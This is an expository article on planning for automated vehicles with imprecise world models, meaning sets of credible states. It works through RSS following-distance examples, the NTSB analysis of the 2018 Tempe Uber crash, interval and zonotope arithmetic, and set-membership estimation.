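# Imprecise world models in autonomous driving: planning with sets of credible states

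## Perception, planning and the single best estimate

An imprecise world model describes a vehicle's surroundings using a set of possible values for some things, where an ordinary model gives a single value. It might give the speed of the car ahead as "28 to 31 m/s", or the class of an object at the kerb as "pedestrian or cyclist". Vehicles ordinarily act on a single best estimate of everything around them, which leaves them vulnerable to mistakes in perception. Researchers in automated driving proposed imprecise models to protect against such mistakes, since a vehicle that plans with one can limit itself to actions that are safe for every possibility in the set.

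### From sensors to a plan

An automated vehicle's cameras record images, its radar measures distance with radio waves, and its lidar measures distance with laser light. Perception software, much of it trained on labelled examples, turns this raw data into a world model. A planner uses the world model to choose a path and a speed, and a controller converts that choice into steering, throttle and brake commands. Engineers call the vehicle running this system the ego vehicle to distinguish it from others on the road.

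Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021), in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, define the world model as a perception algorithm's representation of the ego vehicle's environment and own state. It describes the scene as it is now, and its core is usually an object list with one entry for each road user or other movable object nearby. An entry holds a class (car, pedestrian, cyclist), a position, a size, an orientation and a speed, and perhaps an activity such as "walking". Much current AI research instead uses "world model" for a learned predictor of what will follow if an agent acts, which is the subject of the survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026).

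An ordinary object list is precise in that it gives every attribute exactly one value, though the software may have computed probabilities to produce it. Czarnecki and Salay (2018), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, point out that a perception algorithm can output either a probability distribution over the possible states or a point estimate. With a point estimate, the planner receives "pedestrian, standing, speed 0" but no information about how close in probability the second most likely state was.

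Hoss and colleagues distinguish several kinds of error in the list: errors of state (the software underestimates a road user's speed), of existence (it misses a road user or reports an object that isn't there) and of classification (it classifies a pedestrian as a cyclist).

### When a misperception matters

Czarnecki's lecture slides *Uncertainty-Centric Safety Assurance of ML-Based Perception for Automated Driving* define a misperception as any case where the perception system reports a state *s′* that differs from the true state *s* of the surroundings. In his example, a pedestrian is standing still, but the system reports the pedestrian as walking very slowly, at a speed of 0.1.

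Taken literally, this makes almost every perception a misperception, since no sensor measures speed exactly. Most of these errors don't affect safety. In Czarnecki and Salay's example, a vehicle that overlooks minor roughness in the road gives its passengers a less comfortable ride, while one that overlooks a large pothole may crash.

To separate the two kinds of error, let Safe(*s*) be the set of actions that a given safety rule permits when the state is *s*. The planner does not know *s*, so it picks something from Safe(*s′*). Trouble is possible exactly when Safe(*s′*) contains an action that Safe(*s*) does not, or in symbols:

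$$\text{Safe}(s') \not\subseteq \text{Safe}(s)$$

The perceived state then permits something that the true state forbids. Whether the planner actually picks the forbidden action is partly luck.

The effect of misclassifying the pedestrian depends on where she is. If she is on the far side of a crash barrier, the vehicle can take the same actions whether she is standing or walking, so the mistake is harmless. When she is at the kerb, facing the road, a rule may let the vehicle pass her at full speed if she is standing but require it to slow if she is walking towards its lane. Reporting a walking pedestrian as standing can then be dangerous, while the opposite mistake only delays the vehicle slightly.

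Czarnecki calls a misperception safety-irrelevant when Safe(*s*) = Safe(*s′*). Equality is more than safety strictly needs. If Safe(*s′*) is merely smaller than Safe(*s*), the vehicle gives up some freedom, for instance by braking for a ghost object, but everything it may still do is allowed. (That holds for a rule that looks only at the road ahead. The driver behind may take a different view of sudden braking.)

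### A rule for the following distance

All this presupposes a rule that yields Safe(*s*). Much of the research uses Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS aims to ensure that a vehicle never *causes* a collision, provided that other road users keep within reasonable limits. It does not guarantee that the vehicle will never be in one, because a car surrounded by others in the middle lane of a busy highway can do nothing if one of them swerves into it. RSS expresses five common-sense rules mathematically, such as "right-of-way is given, not taken". The first rule, not to hit someone from behind, becomes a formula for the minimum following distance.

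Suppose the ego vehicle drives at speed $v_r$ (r for rear) behind a lead car at speed $v_f$ (f for front). The worst case that the rule allows for runs as follows. The lead car brakes as hard as it can, at a rate $b_f$. The ego vehicle takes a response time $\rho$ to react, and at worst it spends that time accelerating at its maximum rate $a$. Then it brakes, at a rate of at least $b_r$, until it stands still. The distances are school physics:

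- During the response time the ego vehicle covers $v_r\rho + a\rho^2/2$.
- It is now moving at $v_r + a\rho$. A car that brakes steadily at rate $b$ from speed $v$ needs $v^2/2b$ to stop, so the ego vehicle covers a further $(v_r + a\rho)^2/2b_r$.
- The lead car, before it stops, moves ahead by $v_f^2/2b_f$, and this counts in the ego vehicle's favour.

The gap at the start has to cover the difference:

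$$d_{\min} = \max\left\{0,\; v_r\rho + \frac{a\rho^2}{2} + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right\}$$

This compares only where the cars stop, so it could miss a collision before then. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, works through the possible cases and finds that if the lead car brakes harder than the ego vehicle, the gap is smallest either at the start or when the ego vehicle stops, so checking those two moments is enough. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found that the formula can fail when the ego vehicle has the better brakes, because on paper it may pass through the lead car and still stop behind it. They add a term for that case.

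In a numerical example, both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The response time is 1 s, the ego vehicle may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² and brakes at no less than 4 m/s², and the lead car brakes at no more than 8 m/s², so Hasuo's condition holds. At full acceleration, the ego vehicle covers 30 + 1 = 31 m during the response time and reaches 32 m/s. It then needs 32²/8 = 128 m to stop, while the lead car needs 30²/16 = 56.25 m. The minimum distance is therefore 31 + 128 − 56.25 = 102.75 m, or nearly three and a half seconds of driving at 30 m/s.

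That is a long gap, and it depends heavily on the assumptions. Hasuo quotes a parameter set with the same three accelerations and a response time of 0.3 s, which would shorten the gap to just under 70 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that assuming an unlimited braking rate for the lead car amounts to treating it as stationary, in which case the ego vehicle would need the full 159 m.

With the formula, Safe(*s*) becomes concrete. Beyond 102.75 m the ego vehicle may do as it likes, up to an acceleration of 2 m/s². Once the gap is shorter, it has the response time to react and must then brake at 4 m/s² or more. If the true gap is 150 m and the perception system reports 140 m, the permitted actions are the same and the ten-metre error does no harm. If the true gap is 100 m and the system reports 105 m, the planner may hold its speed or even accelerate when it ought to be braking. An error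 half the size has become a dangerous one because it straddles the limit. (Swap the two figures, and the vehicle brakes without need.)

Errors in measured speed change the minimum distance that the formula gives. Suppose the lead car is travelling at 28 m/s but the system reports 30 m/s. The lead car would stop in 49 m rather than 56.25 m, so the true minimum distance is 110 m. An ego vehicle that keeps exactly 102.75 m is more than 7 m too close, and in the worst case it hits the lead car even though its own data indicate that it is complying with the rule.

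### Perfect perception

The RSS distance formula uses pessimistic assumptions about what the lead car will do but treats the measurements as correct. Koopman and colleagues write that "RSS simply assumes that distance is known", and Czarnecki's slides have the note "Assumes perfect perception" next to the distance rule. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues start from the same objection in *PURSS* (2020) and, to address it, extend the RSS rules from single states to sets of states. Li, Wu and colleagues also object, in *Perceptual Risk-Aware Adaptive Responsibility Sensitive Safety for Autonomous Driving*, that RSS does not consider perceptual risks.

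RSS treats sensing separately from its distance formula, using a statistical model of sensing errors and enough redundant sensors that at least two independent subsystems can detect any object. The formula has no term for measurement error, so a planner that applies it to a precise world model behaves the same way whether the reported 30 m/s is reliable or a guess.

An obvious fix is to add a fixed margin, say ten metres, to every distance. Fixed margins help somewhat with distances and speeds, although a margin large enough for fog is unnecessarily large on a clear day. They do little for classes such as "bicycle", which are not numbers that can be adjusted, and a wrong class can change the prediction of where an object is going.

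### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle, a modified Volvo controlled by a developmental driving system, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a multi-lane road where there was no crosswalk. An operator sat behind the wheel to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the system computed in the last seconds before the crash.

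The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the system tracked her from then on. The failure was in how the software used her classification. It could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", and it inferred the object's goal from that label. For example, a vehicle or a bicycle in a travel lane would normally be assigned the goal of continuing along that lane. The system then predicted a path from the goal and the object's earlier positions. An object labelled "other" had no goal, and the system treated it as static. Whenever the label changed, the system discarded the earlier positions and started a new tracking history.

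| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none; not in the ego vehicle's path |
| 5.2 | other | static |
| 4.2 | vehicle | static |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | vehicle and other, alternating | next lane and static, alternating |
| 2.6 | bicycle | static |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane to the left |
| 1.5 | other | static, partly in the ego vehicle's lane |
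| 1.2 | bicycle | in the ego vehicle's lane |

Each time the system changed its label for her, it treated her as a newly detected object. She was walking steadily across the road the whole time, but the system never had much more than a second of that movement on which to base its prediction. Each label also gave her either a goal of travelling along the lane or no goal at all. The system never classified her as a pedestrian. According to the NTSB, its design made no provision for people who cross outside a crosswalk.

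When the system finally recognised an imminent collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, avoiding it would have required braking harder than the 7 m/s² Uber allowed. The software then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do because of concern about false alarms. After that, it began only a gradual slowdown and alerted the operator, who had been looking down towards her phone. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, with Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors. Perception was therefore one of several factors in the crash, but it shows most clearly how a single best estimate can discard information.

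If the planner had been told "pedestrian, cyclist or vehicle", it could have slowed down, which was acceptable in all three cases. Continuing at 45 mph was acceptable if the object was a vehicle or cyclist staying in the next lane, but not if it was a pedestrian crossing the road. The car also had enough room to stop. At 3.9 seconds before impact, it was about 74 m from the point of collision and travelling at 20 m/s. If it had braked at a moderate 4 m/s², building up to that rate no faster than Uber's own limit on abrupt braking allowed, it would have stopped in about 58 m.

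Braking late might still have prevented the collision. Volvo simulated the crash with the car's factory-fitted emergency braking, which was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The brakes came on only 1.4 seconds before impact, but the car still avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement, because slowing gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo assumed ideal sensors, so these results are somewhat optimistic.

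A set of labels would have helped only if it included "pedestrian", which Uber's software never proposed. The software proposed only "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and Uber's path rules did not predict that any of these would cross the road from the side. The planner would also have needed the record of her movement, however she was classified. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes how Uber fixed this second problem by changing the software to keep earlier positions when the class changes. Uber then replayed the sensor data from the crash and reported that the new version would have recognised a pedestrian at about 88 m and started braking more than four seconds before impact. The new version contained other changes too, so we cannot tell from the replay how much of the improvement came from keeping the history.

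### Noise and ignorance

An object's label can waver for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data, as when the object is far away, the light is poor and the sensor returns vary from one moment to the next. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the software has learned. It may have been trained on very few examples of people pushing bicycles across a road at night, for instance, and more training data would reduce the uncertainty, while a second look with the same software may not. Czarnecki and Salay list seven sources of perceptual uncertainty, and they separate the range, resolution and noise of the sensors from the coverage of the training situations and from uncertainty about what the model has learned. A common way to distinguish the two kinds is to train several networks separately and compare their answers, since, as *World Models* (2026) explains, strong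 disagreement signals that they are extrapolating beyond their training data. Czarnecki's slides define the epistemic part as the entropy of the averaged answer minus the average entropy of the individual answers, where entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. If every network gives "pedestrian" and "cyclist" 50% each, the difference is zero and the uncertainty is all aleatoric. If half of the networks are certain of "pedestrian" and the other half are certain of "cyclist", the uncertainty is all epistemic. The average is 50% each in both cases, so a planner that receives only the average, or only a winning label, cannot tell them apart.

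## What an imprecise world model is

If the software can't determine whether an object is a pedestrian or a cyclist, the simplest way to tell the planner is to give it both labels. Salay and colleagues built a general scheme around this idea in PURSS (perceptual uncertainty aware RSS), a position paper that shared the best paper award at the SafeAI 2020 workshop.

The approach starts with a schema, a fixed vocabulary for world models. A schema lists the classes of thing that may appear, arranged in a tree from general to specific, and the attributes of each class. Some attributes, such as speed, come straight from perception. The software derives others, such as the minimum following distance, from these.

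A precise world model fills in the schema with one class for every object and one value for every attribute. An imprecise world model fills in sets. Let *x* be a precise model with entries $x_1, \dots, x_n$ (classes included), and let *S* be an imprecise model with sets $S_1, \dots, S_n$ in the same places. Then *S* covers *x* when

$$x_i \in S_i \quad \text{for every } i = 1, \dots, n$$

An imprecise model covers a world only if every value in that world falls within the model's set for it. If *S* gives the lead car's speed as 28 to 32 m/s and its distance as 109 to 111 m, it covers a world where the car is 110 m away and travelling at 29 m/s, but not one where the car is at the same distance and travelling at 27 m/s. A precise model is the special case in which every set has one member, so it covers only itself.

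The precise models that *S* covers form its credible set, and they come with a stated confidence. If *s* is the true state, the claim is

$$P(S \text{ covers } s) \geq 1 - \varepsilon$$

where ε is the miss rate that the designer is willing to accept. Hoss and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian whose position lies between 29 m and 31 m with a confidence of 95%, which makes ε 5%. A planner that receives *S* may then take only actions that are safe in every world *S* covers.

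The confidence level applies to the whole model. Suppose the speed and the distance each have an interval that misses the truth 5% of the time. If the two errors never coincide, both intervals are correct in only 90% of cases. With twenty such attributes, the individual confidence levels don't guarantee that all the intervals are ever correct at once. To guarantee 95% confidence in all twenty values without knowing how their errors are related, a designer needs 99.75% confidence in each.

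### Lifting a world model piece by piece

Lifting turns a schema for single values into a schema for sets. Czarnecki's slides give a rule for each kind of element, illustrated here with a car ahead.

| Element | Precise | Lifted | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class | front vehicle | lane obstruction | replace the class with a superclass |
| Speed | 30 m/s | 28 to 32 m/s | replace the number with an interval |
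| Turn signal | off | off or left | replace the value with a list |
| Minimum following distance | 102.75 m | 95 to 110 m | recalculate from the lifted values |

The speeds come from a talk in which Salay and colleagues lift this following-distance rule. Their perception system estimates the lead car's speed as 30 m/s with a variance of 1, which gives an interval of 29 to 31 m/s at 68% confidence and 28 to 32 m/s at 95%. With the numbers used earlier, the ego vehicle needs 159 m to react and stop. At 95% confidence, the lead car needs between 28²/16 = 49 m and 32²/16 = 64 m, so the required gap is between 95 m and 110 m. At 68% confidence, it is between about 99 m and 106 m. A planner that must be safe across the whole 95% interval keeps 110 m, which is exactly enough in the earlier case where the lead car was reported at 30 m/s but was travelling at 28 m/s.

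For classes, Czarnecki uses a small tree that describes the lane ahead:

- any
  - no lane obstruction in front
  - lane obstruction in front
    - static obstruction
    - front vehicle

The planner in his example can continue, stop or follow. If the software detects something in the lane but cannot tell whether it is parked or moving, it goes up one level and reports "lane obstruction". The planner then cannot continue, and it cannot follow because the obstruction may be a parked lorry. Stopping is right whether the obstruction is parked or moving. If the software cannot tell whether the lane is clear, it goes up further, to "any".

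A superclass expresses doubt less precisely than a list of candidates. Suppose the software can't tell whether there is "no obstruction" or a "front vehicle". The lowest class in the tree that covers both is "any", which also includes a static obstruction that no sensor suggested. A list can contain just the two candidates. However, a superclass can have attributes of its own. Every obstruction has a distance, so the software can report "obstruction, 109 to 111 m" before it identifies the object. The perception requirements on Czarnecki's slides follow this pattern, requiring only a distance for an obstruction in general, and a speed as well once the system can tell front vehicles from static objects.

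Class and speed also depend on each other. If the object ahead is either static or a car moving at 28 to 32 m/s, the minimum distance is either 159 m or between 95 m and 110 m. A schema that permits only one interval has to record the speed as 0 to 32 m/s, which includes speeds that fit neither possibility, such as 15 m/s. That does no harm here, because the static object is still the worst case, but it can in other situations. For example, a cyclist near a crossing may be waiting, or may be riding fast enough to be gone before the ego vehicle arrives, and the way is clear in both cases. The single interval adds all the speeds in between, including the one at which the cyclist and the ego vehicle would collide.

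### Accuracy and precision

A report can be accurate or precise without being both. *Perceptual Precision*, a paper on human perception, counts an experience as accurate if the world is the way the experience specifies. By that standard, if a car is travelling at 28.4 m/s, a report of "between 28 and 32 m/s" is accurate and the more precise "30 m/s" is not. Salay and colleagues use the phrase "precise but inaccurate" for a system's report that a standing pedestrian is walking slowly.

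An imprecise report is called an under-perception, as opposed to a misperception. An under-perception leaves some detail of the true state open, so a planner can respond by being careful, whereas a misperception gives it no such warning. The term "misperception" is also more useful when reports are sets, because nearly every report of a single speed is a misperception, while an interval is one only if the true speed lies outside it.

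A set can also be wrong. An interval of 29 to 31 m/s is both imprecise and inaccurate if the car is travelling at 28 m/s. A system that reports 0 to 100 m/s for every car will always be accurate, but its intervals will be too wide to use for driving.

Measurement engineers have reached a similar position. Czarnecki and Salay describe how they have largely stopped stating accuracy, because the true value of a quantity is generally unknown and unknowable. Following the standard guide to measurement, they instead report an uncertainty, the spread of values that one could reasonably attribute to the quantity, which is close to a credible set. The guide also requires them to look for systematic errors as well as random ones. For example, a radar that always reads 2 m/s too high produces intervals that are narrow but in the wrong place. Subtracting 2 m/s moves them back, but the intervals should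 also be widened to account for the remaining doubt about the correction.

### Distributions, margins and ranked guesses

Perception software often computes a probability distribution, from which a set can be derived. Hoss and colleagues give the example of a Gaussian (a bell curve) over positions, from which one can read off an interval at the desired confidence. The set leaves out how likely each value is. A bell curve over speed might make 30 m/s much more likely than 28.1 m/s, but the interval from 28 to 32 m/s only shows that both are included. The set also doesn't show why it is wide. "Pedestrian or cyclist" could result from a noisy image or from a gap in the training data.

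Keeping the weighting can shorten the required distance. *Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty* (Bernhard, Hart and colleagues, 2022) keeps it and extends RSS with a risk threshold, which limits the probability that the vehicle uses a shorter safe distance than it would under perfect perception. In the running example with a threshold of 5%, the whole 5% can go to the slow end of the bell curve, because only a slow lead car lengthens the required distance. The speed is below 28.36 m/s with 5% probability, and at that speed the required distance is 108.75 m. The 95% interval led to 110 m because half of its miss rate falls on speeds above 32 m/s, which are harmless here.

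The saving is only 1.25 m, and a set can achieve it too if the perception software reports "at least 28.36 m/s". But the software then has to select the dangerous end of the speed range, which is the fast end for a car coming up from behind in the next lane. A two-sided interval is a sensible default for software that serves several manoeuvres at once, while a distribution leaves the choice of end to the planner.

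The intervals can also apply to probabilities. *Conservative Perception Models* (2025) models a car with automatic braking as an interval Markov decision process, which gives each transition between situations a range of probabilities instead of a single value. A credal set, which is a set of whole probability distributions, generalises these intervals. The ranges bound how the perception component behaves over many encounters, whereas a credible set describes what may be on the road now. The method produces a model that is conservative with a probability the user chooses, and its tests include the object detector YOLO11 in the driving simulator CARLA.

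A fixed safety margin resembles an interval that never changes width. Even when the speed error is constant, a margin in metres does not match it, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. An error of 2 m/s adds 7.25 m to the required distance when the lead car travels at 30 m/s, but only 2.25 m at 10 m/s. Intervals on the speed produce the right extra distance in each case.

A ranked list of hypotheses looks more like a set, but it comes with no stated chance that the truth is on the list, and a planner that acts only on the top entry is again using a single best estimate. In *Towards a Multi-Hypothesis Road Representation for Automated Driving*, Dierkes, Maurer and colleagues drop the ranking. They represent the layout of the road, which software often has to guess from worn or missing markings. The start of an off-ramp, for example, looks like a widening lane when the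 software doesn't yet have enough evidence of the marking between the two lanes. Software that must choose one layout may choose the wrong one, so Dierkes and colleagues give the planner both. The planner can then keep to the strip of constant width, which is drivable in either layout.

Their representation is deliberately qualitative, and they don't claim that their worked example lists every hypothesis. The list would count as a credible set only if someone showed how often it includes the true layout.

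### Errors that go together

Lifting each attribute separately causes trouble once the software starts to calculate. Interval arithmetic gives every sum and difference the widest range that its inputs allow:

$$[a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c,\; b + d] \qquad [a, b] - [c, d] = [a - d,\; b - c]$$

Interval subtraction pairs the smallest value of one quantity with the largest value of the other. This gives the correct range if the two vary independently, but it can give too wide a range if they don't. For example, if *x* lies between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic puts *x* − *x* between −1 and 1, although the answer is always 0. Mathematicians call this the dependency problem.

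A vehicle that stores positions on a map can run straight into it. Suppose the ego vehicle locates itself 500 m along a road, give or take 2 m. Its radar puts the lead car 112 m ahead, give or take 0.5 m. The world model records map positions, so the lead car goes in at 612 m, give or take 2.5 m. Later the planner subtracts one position from the other to recover the gap:

$$[609.5,\; 614.5] - [498,\; 502] = [107.5,\; 116.5]$$

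The required distance is 110 m, so the ego vehicle has to brake. Yet the radar measured the gap to within half a metre, and it is at least 111.5 m. If the ego vehicle is really 2 m further along the road than estimated, so is the lead car. The two intervals don't preserve that link, so they allow gaps that the radar measurement rules out, and the vehicle brakes unnecessarily.

On a graph with the ego vehicle's position on one axis and the lead car's on the other, the two intervals form a box of 4 m by 5 m. The pairs of positions that can actually occur fill a thin slanted strip inside it, with a fifth of the area. A zonotope can describe the strip exactly. It consists of a centre and a list of line segments, one for each independent source of error:

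$$\begin{pmatrix} x_{\text{ego}} \\ x_{\text{lead}} \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 500 \\ 612 \end{pmatrix} + \beta_1 \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix} + \beta_2 \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad -1 \leq \beta_1, \beta_2 \leq 1$$

Here β₁ is the map error, which shifts both cars by the same amount, and β₂ is the radar error, which shifts only the lead car. When the planner subtracts the first row from the second, the map error cancels, leaving 112 + 0.5β₂. This is between 111.5 m and 112.5 m, so the ego vehicle can continue.

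Ellipsoids can also record such links. They suit Gaussian errors, because points of equal probability under a two-dimensional Gaussian lie on an ellipse. However, adding two ellipsoids generally gives a shape that isn't an ellipsoid, so the software has to draw a larger ellipsoid around it. To add two zonotopes, the software only has to add their centres and join their lists of segments. The lists get longer with each addition, so the software must occasionally shorten them, which makes the shape slightly larger.

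The following-distance formula contains squares, which a zonotope cannot reproduce exactly. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s, give or take 1 m/s, and its radar measures no difference between its speed and the lead car's. If the two speeds are treated as independent intervals, the worst case is an ego vehicle at 31 m/s behind a lead car at 29 m/s, which requires 115.6 m. But both speeds equal 30 + β, with the same β between −1 and 1, so the true worst case is both cars at 31 m/s, which requires 108.1 m. The square of 30 + β is 900 + 60β + β². Zonotope arithmetic keeps the first two terms and replaces β² with an independent error between 0 and 1. The resulting distance is about 6 cm too long, compared with 7.5 m too long for plain intervals.

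A zonotope can represent only roughly linear relationships between variables, and it can't have gaps. If one zonotope covers the obstruction, which is either standing still or moving at 28 to 32 m/s, it must also include all the speeds in between. To exclude those speeds, the software would have to keep a separate zonotope for each class.

### Objects that may not exist

The covering relation compares entries in the same places, which presupposes that both models contain the same objects. Errors of existence break that assumption.

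The natural way to represent an object that may not exist is to give it an attribute with the value "present", "absent" or both. Hoss and colleagues write that perception software usually expresses existence as a probability between 0 and 1, so the designer needs a rule for when "present" may be dropped. If the permitted miss rate is 5%, the software could drop an object that has a 1% probability of existing, provided nothing else uses up the 5%. It could not drop ten such objects, because the chance that at least one of them is real may be as high as 10%. The planner has to treat any object kept as "present or absent" as real, because only the worlds that contain the object restrict what the vehicle may do.

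Czarnecki's tree avoids this problem by classifying the lane instead of the object. "No lane obstruction" is one of its classes, and "any" covers both empty and occupied lanes.

Whether an error counts as a wrong position or a wrong claim of existence can depend on how testers match objects. To evaluate perception, they match each reported object to a real one nearby, often with a fixed limit such as 2 m between their centres. With that limit, a car reported 1.9 m from its real position counts as a position error, but one reported 2.1 m away counts as a missed car plus a ghost. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define failures by their effect on safety, which makes the distinction unnecessary. A safety-critical miss occurs when the perceived situation is not dangerous by the RSS rules but the real one is, and a safety-critical ghost is the reverse. Hoss and colleagues, who describe these definitions,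 knew of no demonstration on real data.

An object that perception misses entirely is harder to account for, because it has no entry in the object list whose intervals could be widened. If the planner treats the list as complete, the list covers only worlds with no other objects, however wide the intervals. To cover missed objects, the world model has to describe space as well. It can mark each region as free, occupied or unknown, where "unknown" means that the region could be either free or occupied. The area behind a parked van is unknown, so the model covers a world where a child is standing there, and the planner slows down. (RSS has a rule that requires caution where visibility is limited.) But if the software marks a region as free when a pedestrian is standing in it in plain view, the true state lies outside the credible set, and the model can account for the error only through a miss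 rate that allowed for it.

Sometimes the software can detect that there are people at a bus stop but can't count them. If there could be up to ten people, each either present or absent, there are 1,024 possible worlds. A planner rarely needs to check them all. The RSS distance rule applies to one other road user at a time, so ten checks are enough. If the vehicle has to stay clear of the whole bus stop anyway, the world model can record "pedestrians somewhere in this area" without specifying how many.

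Lanes cause the same difficulty, because a road with two lanes and a road with three do not have matching entries. Dierkes and colleagues divide the road along its length into stretches, cutting it wherever the hypotheses start or stop differing, and list the possible layouts of each stretch separately. Their example has four stretches with two, one, two and four layouts. This takes nine short descriptions, whereas listing complete roads could take as many as sixteen. The separate lists also show the planner where the hypotheses disagree.

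Some objects don't fit any class in the schema. A horse on the road is not a vehicle, a pedestrian or a cyclist, so a list with all three labels still doesn't cover it. The label "any" at the top of the tree covers the horse only if it includes more than the classes below it, and only if the planner attaches suitably loose assumptions to it, such as movement in any direction. Uber's software had a class called "other", but it treated everything in that class as static, which was in effect another precise guess. Hoss and colleagues report the term "ontological uncertainty" for aspects of the environment that the designers are completely unaware of. Even the reference data omit these aspects, so comparing against those data will not reveal them.

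In other cases the class exists but its boundaries are vague. Czarnecki and Salay define a pedestrian as a person within a road who is neither a vehicle occupant nor a rider. This makes someone pushing a bicycle a pedestrian, but it leaves unclear whether a child on a toy scooter is a rider. People who label training images may well disagree about such cases, and then there is no settled correct label for the set to contain. A set still has an advantage over a single label, because "pedestrian or cyclist" is acceptable however the disagreement is resolved.

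### Models without an object list

An end-to-end driving network maps camera images directly to a path or a steering command. Its intermediate values are long lists of numbers that nobody has assigned to a car or a speed, so the lifting rules can't be applied to them. A set of paths from the network would represent uncertainty about what to do rather than about what is there. When the road ahead is blocked, the network may rate passing on the left and passing on the right as equally plausible, but including both paths in the set doesn't make either of them safe.

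A more promising approach is to check the network's output without changing the network. Czarnecki's slides place RSS next to the driving system as a constraint on its actions. The check needs a proposed action and a world model, regardless of how the system chose the action. A separate perception channel could therefore supply an imprecise object list to the check while the network drives. The vehicle then needs the conventional perception software that an end-to-end design was supposed to eliminate, and its safety depends on the credible sets from that channel.

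Learned world models, which predict what will follow if an agent acts, raise the problem in another form. *Towards Safe World Models* describes how such a model builds an internal state, or belief, from its history:

$$z_t = e_\theta(h_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is the history up to time *t*, $e_\theta$ is a trained encoder, and $z_t$ is usually a long vector. Some of these models organise their predictions around objects or occupied space, and one can lift those in the usual way. In others the state is latent, meaning that training alone determined what its numbers represent.

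Drawing a set *Z* around a latent state is easy, and so is giving it the shape of a box or a zonotope. The difficulty is to say what the set covers. A car has a true speed whether or not anyone measures it, but there is no true $z_t$ apart from the encoder that produced it. The set needs a translation into quantities that a safety rule can use. If a decoder *g* converts a latent state into, say, the distance and speed of the lead car, then *Z* becomes an ordinary imprecise model:

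$$S = \{\, g(z) : z \in Z \,\}$$

*S* covers the true state if the decoded values include the true distance and speed. The confidence now depends on the decoder's errors as well as the encoder's, so a designer has to allow for both.

A set around $z_t$ also cannot restore distinctions that the encoder has lost. If the encoder turns a standing pedestrian and a slowly walking one into the same vector, the decoder receives the same input in both cases and can be correct about both only if it returns a set itself. *Towards Safe World Models* distinguishes a state that is sufficient for the task from one that is sufficient for safety. A state can be the first without being the second, because a difference that hardly affects the prediction of the next image may decide whether the vehicle is allowed to pass. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) proposes that a model's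 representation should preserve whatever changes the boundaries of action. In terms of Safe(*s*), the encoder may merge two states only if they permit the same actions.

Some researchers define the set over the model's dynamics instead. *World Models* describes RAMBO-RL, a method that trains a policy against an adversary, which alters the predicted dynamics to minimize the policy's performance within a constrained set of plausible dynamics. This resembles planning for every state in a credible set, except that the set contains ways the world might develop from a given state. The method offers no protection if that state is wrong.

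Work on uncertainty in latent states is recent. *DreamLedger* (2026), a paper on when to refuse a world model's predictions, cites a 2025 paper on video generation with calibrated uncertainty and a 2026 paper on the limitations of uncertainty estimates in latent space. According to an article from the University of York, uncertainty bounds and safety constraints often remain outside the learned model. Engineers who want a credible set from such a model therefore have to build it from the model's outputs and check it against recorded drives with known distances and speeds.

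## How a perception system can compute a set of credible states

A credible set is useful only if there is a reason to trust its stated confidence. The reason can be a hard limit on a sensor's error, a probability distribution the software has computed, or a record of the software's past errors. All three can produce an interval such as 28 to 32 m/s for the lead car's speed, but they depend on different assumptions and fail in different conditions.

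### Bounded errors

Set-membership estimation starts from a limit on every error. For example, the engineers may assume that the radar never misreads a speed by more than 2 m/s. Within that limit the method treats every error as possible and ignores which errors are more likely. *Set-Membership Estimation in Shared Situational Awareness for Automated Vehicles in Occluded Scenarios* (2021) applies it to traffic in which some road users are hidden from view. The software repeats three steps:

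1. **Predict:** it works out every state that the object could have reached since the last cycle.
2. **Intersect:** it keeps only those states that are also consistent with the new measurement.
3. **Enclose:** it replaces the result with a simple shape that contains it, so that the next cycle is quick to compute.

Suppose the lead car's speed was between 28 and 32 m/s a tenth of a second ago. The car can brake at up to 8 m/s² and accelerate at up to 2 m/s², so it has lost at most 0.8 m/s or gained at most 0.2 m/s, and the predicted interval is 27.2 to 32.2 m/s. The radar now reads 31 m/s, which means a true speed between 29 and 33 m/s. The overlap is

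$$[27.2,\; 32.2] \cap [29,\; 33] = [29,\; 32.2]$$

This interval is narrower than both of the intervals used to compute it. The lower bound on the lead car's speed is now 29 m/s, so the required following distance falls from 110 m to 106.4 m. If the limits hold, the true speed lies in both intervals and therefore in their overlap, however often the software repeats the cycle, so the miss rate ε is zero.

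The limits may not hold, and the method can sometimes detect this. If the radar had read 36 m/s, the measurement would allow only 34 to 38 m/s, which does not overlap with the prediction. No speed would satisfy every assumption, so at least one assumption would be false. The radar might have erred by more than 2 m/s, the lead car might have accelerated harder than the model permits, or the radar might have picked up a different car. The empty intersection doesn't show which. The check also misses some violations, because a radar that reads 3 m/s too high will often still give an interval that overlaps with the prediction. Engineers still use the check to find faults in machinery, and *A Comparison of Set-Based Observers for Nonlinear Systems* (2026) cites research on that use.

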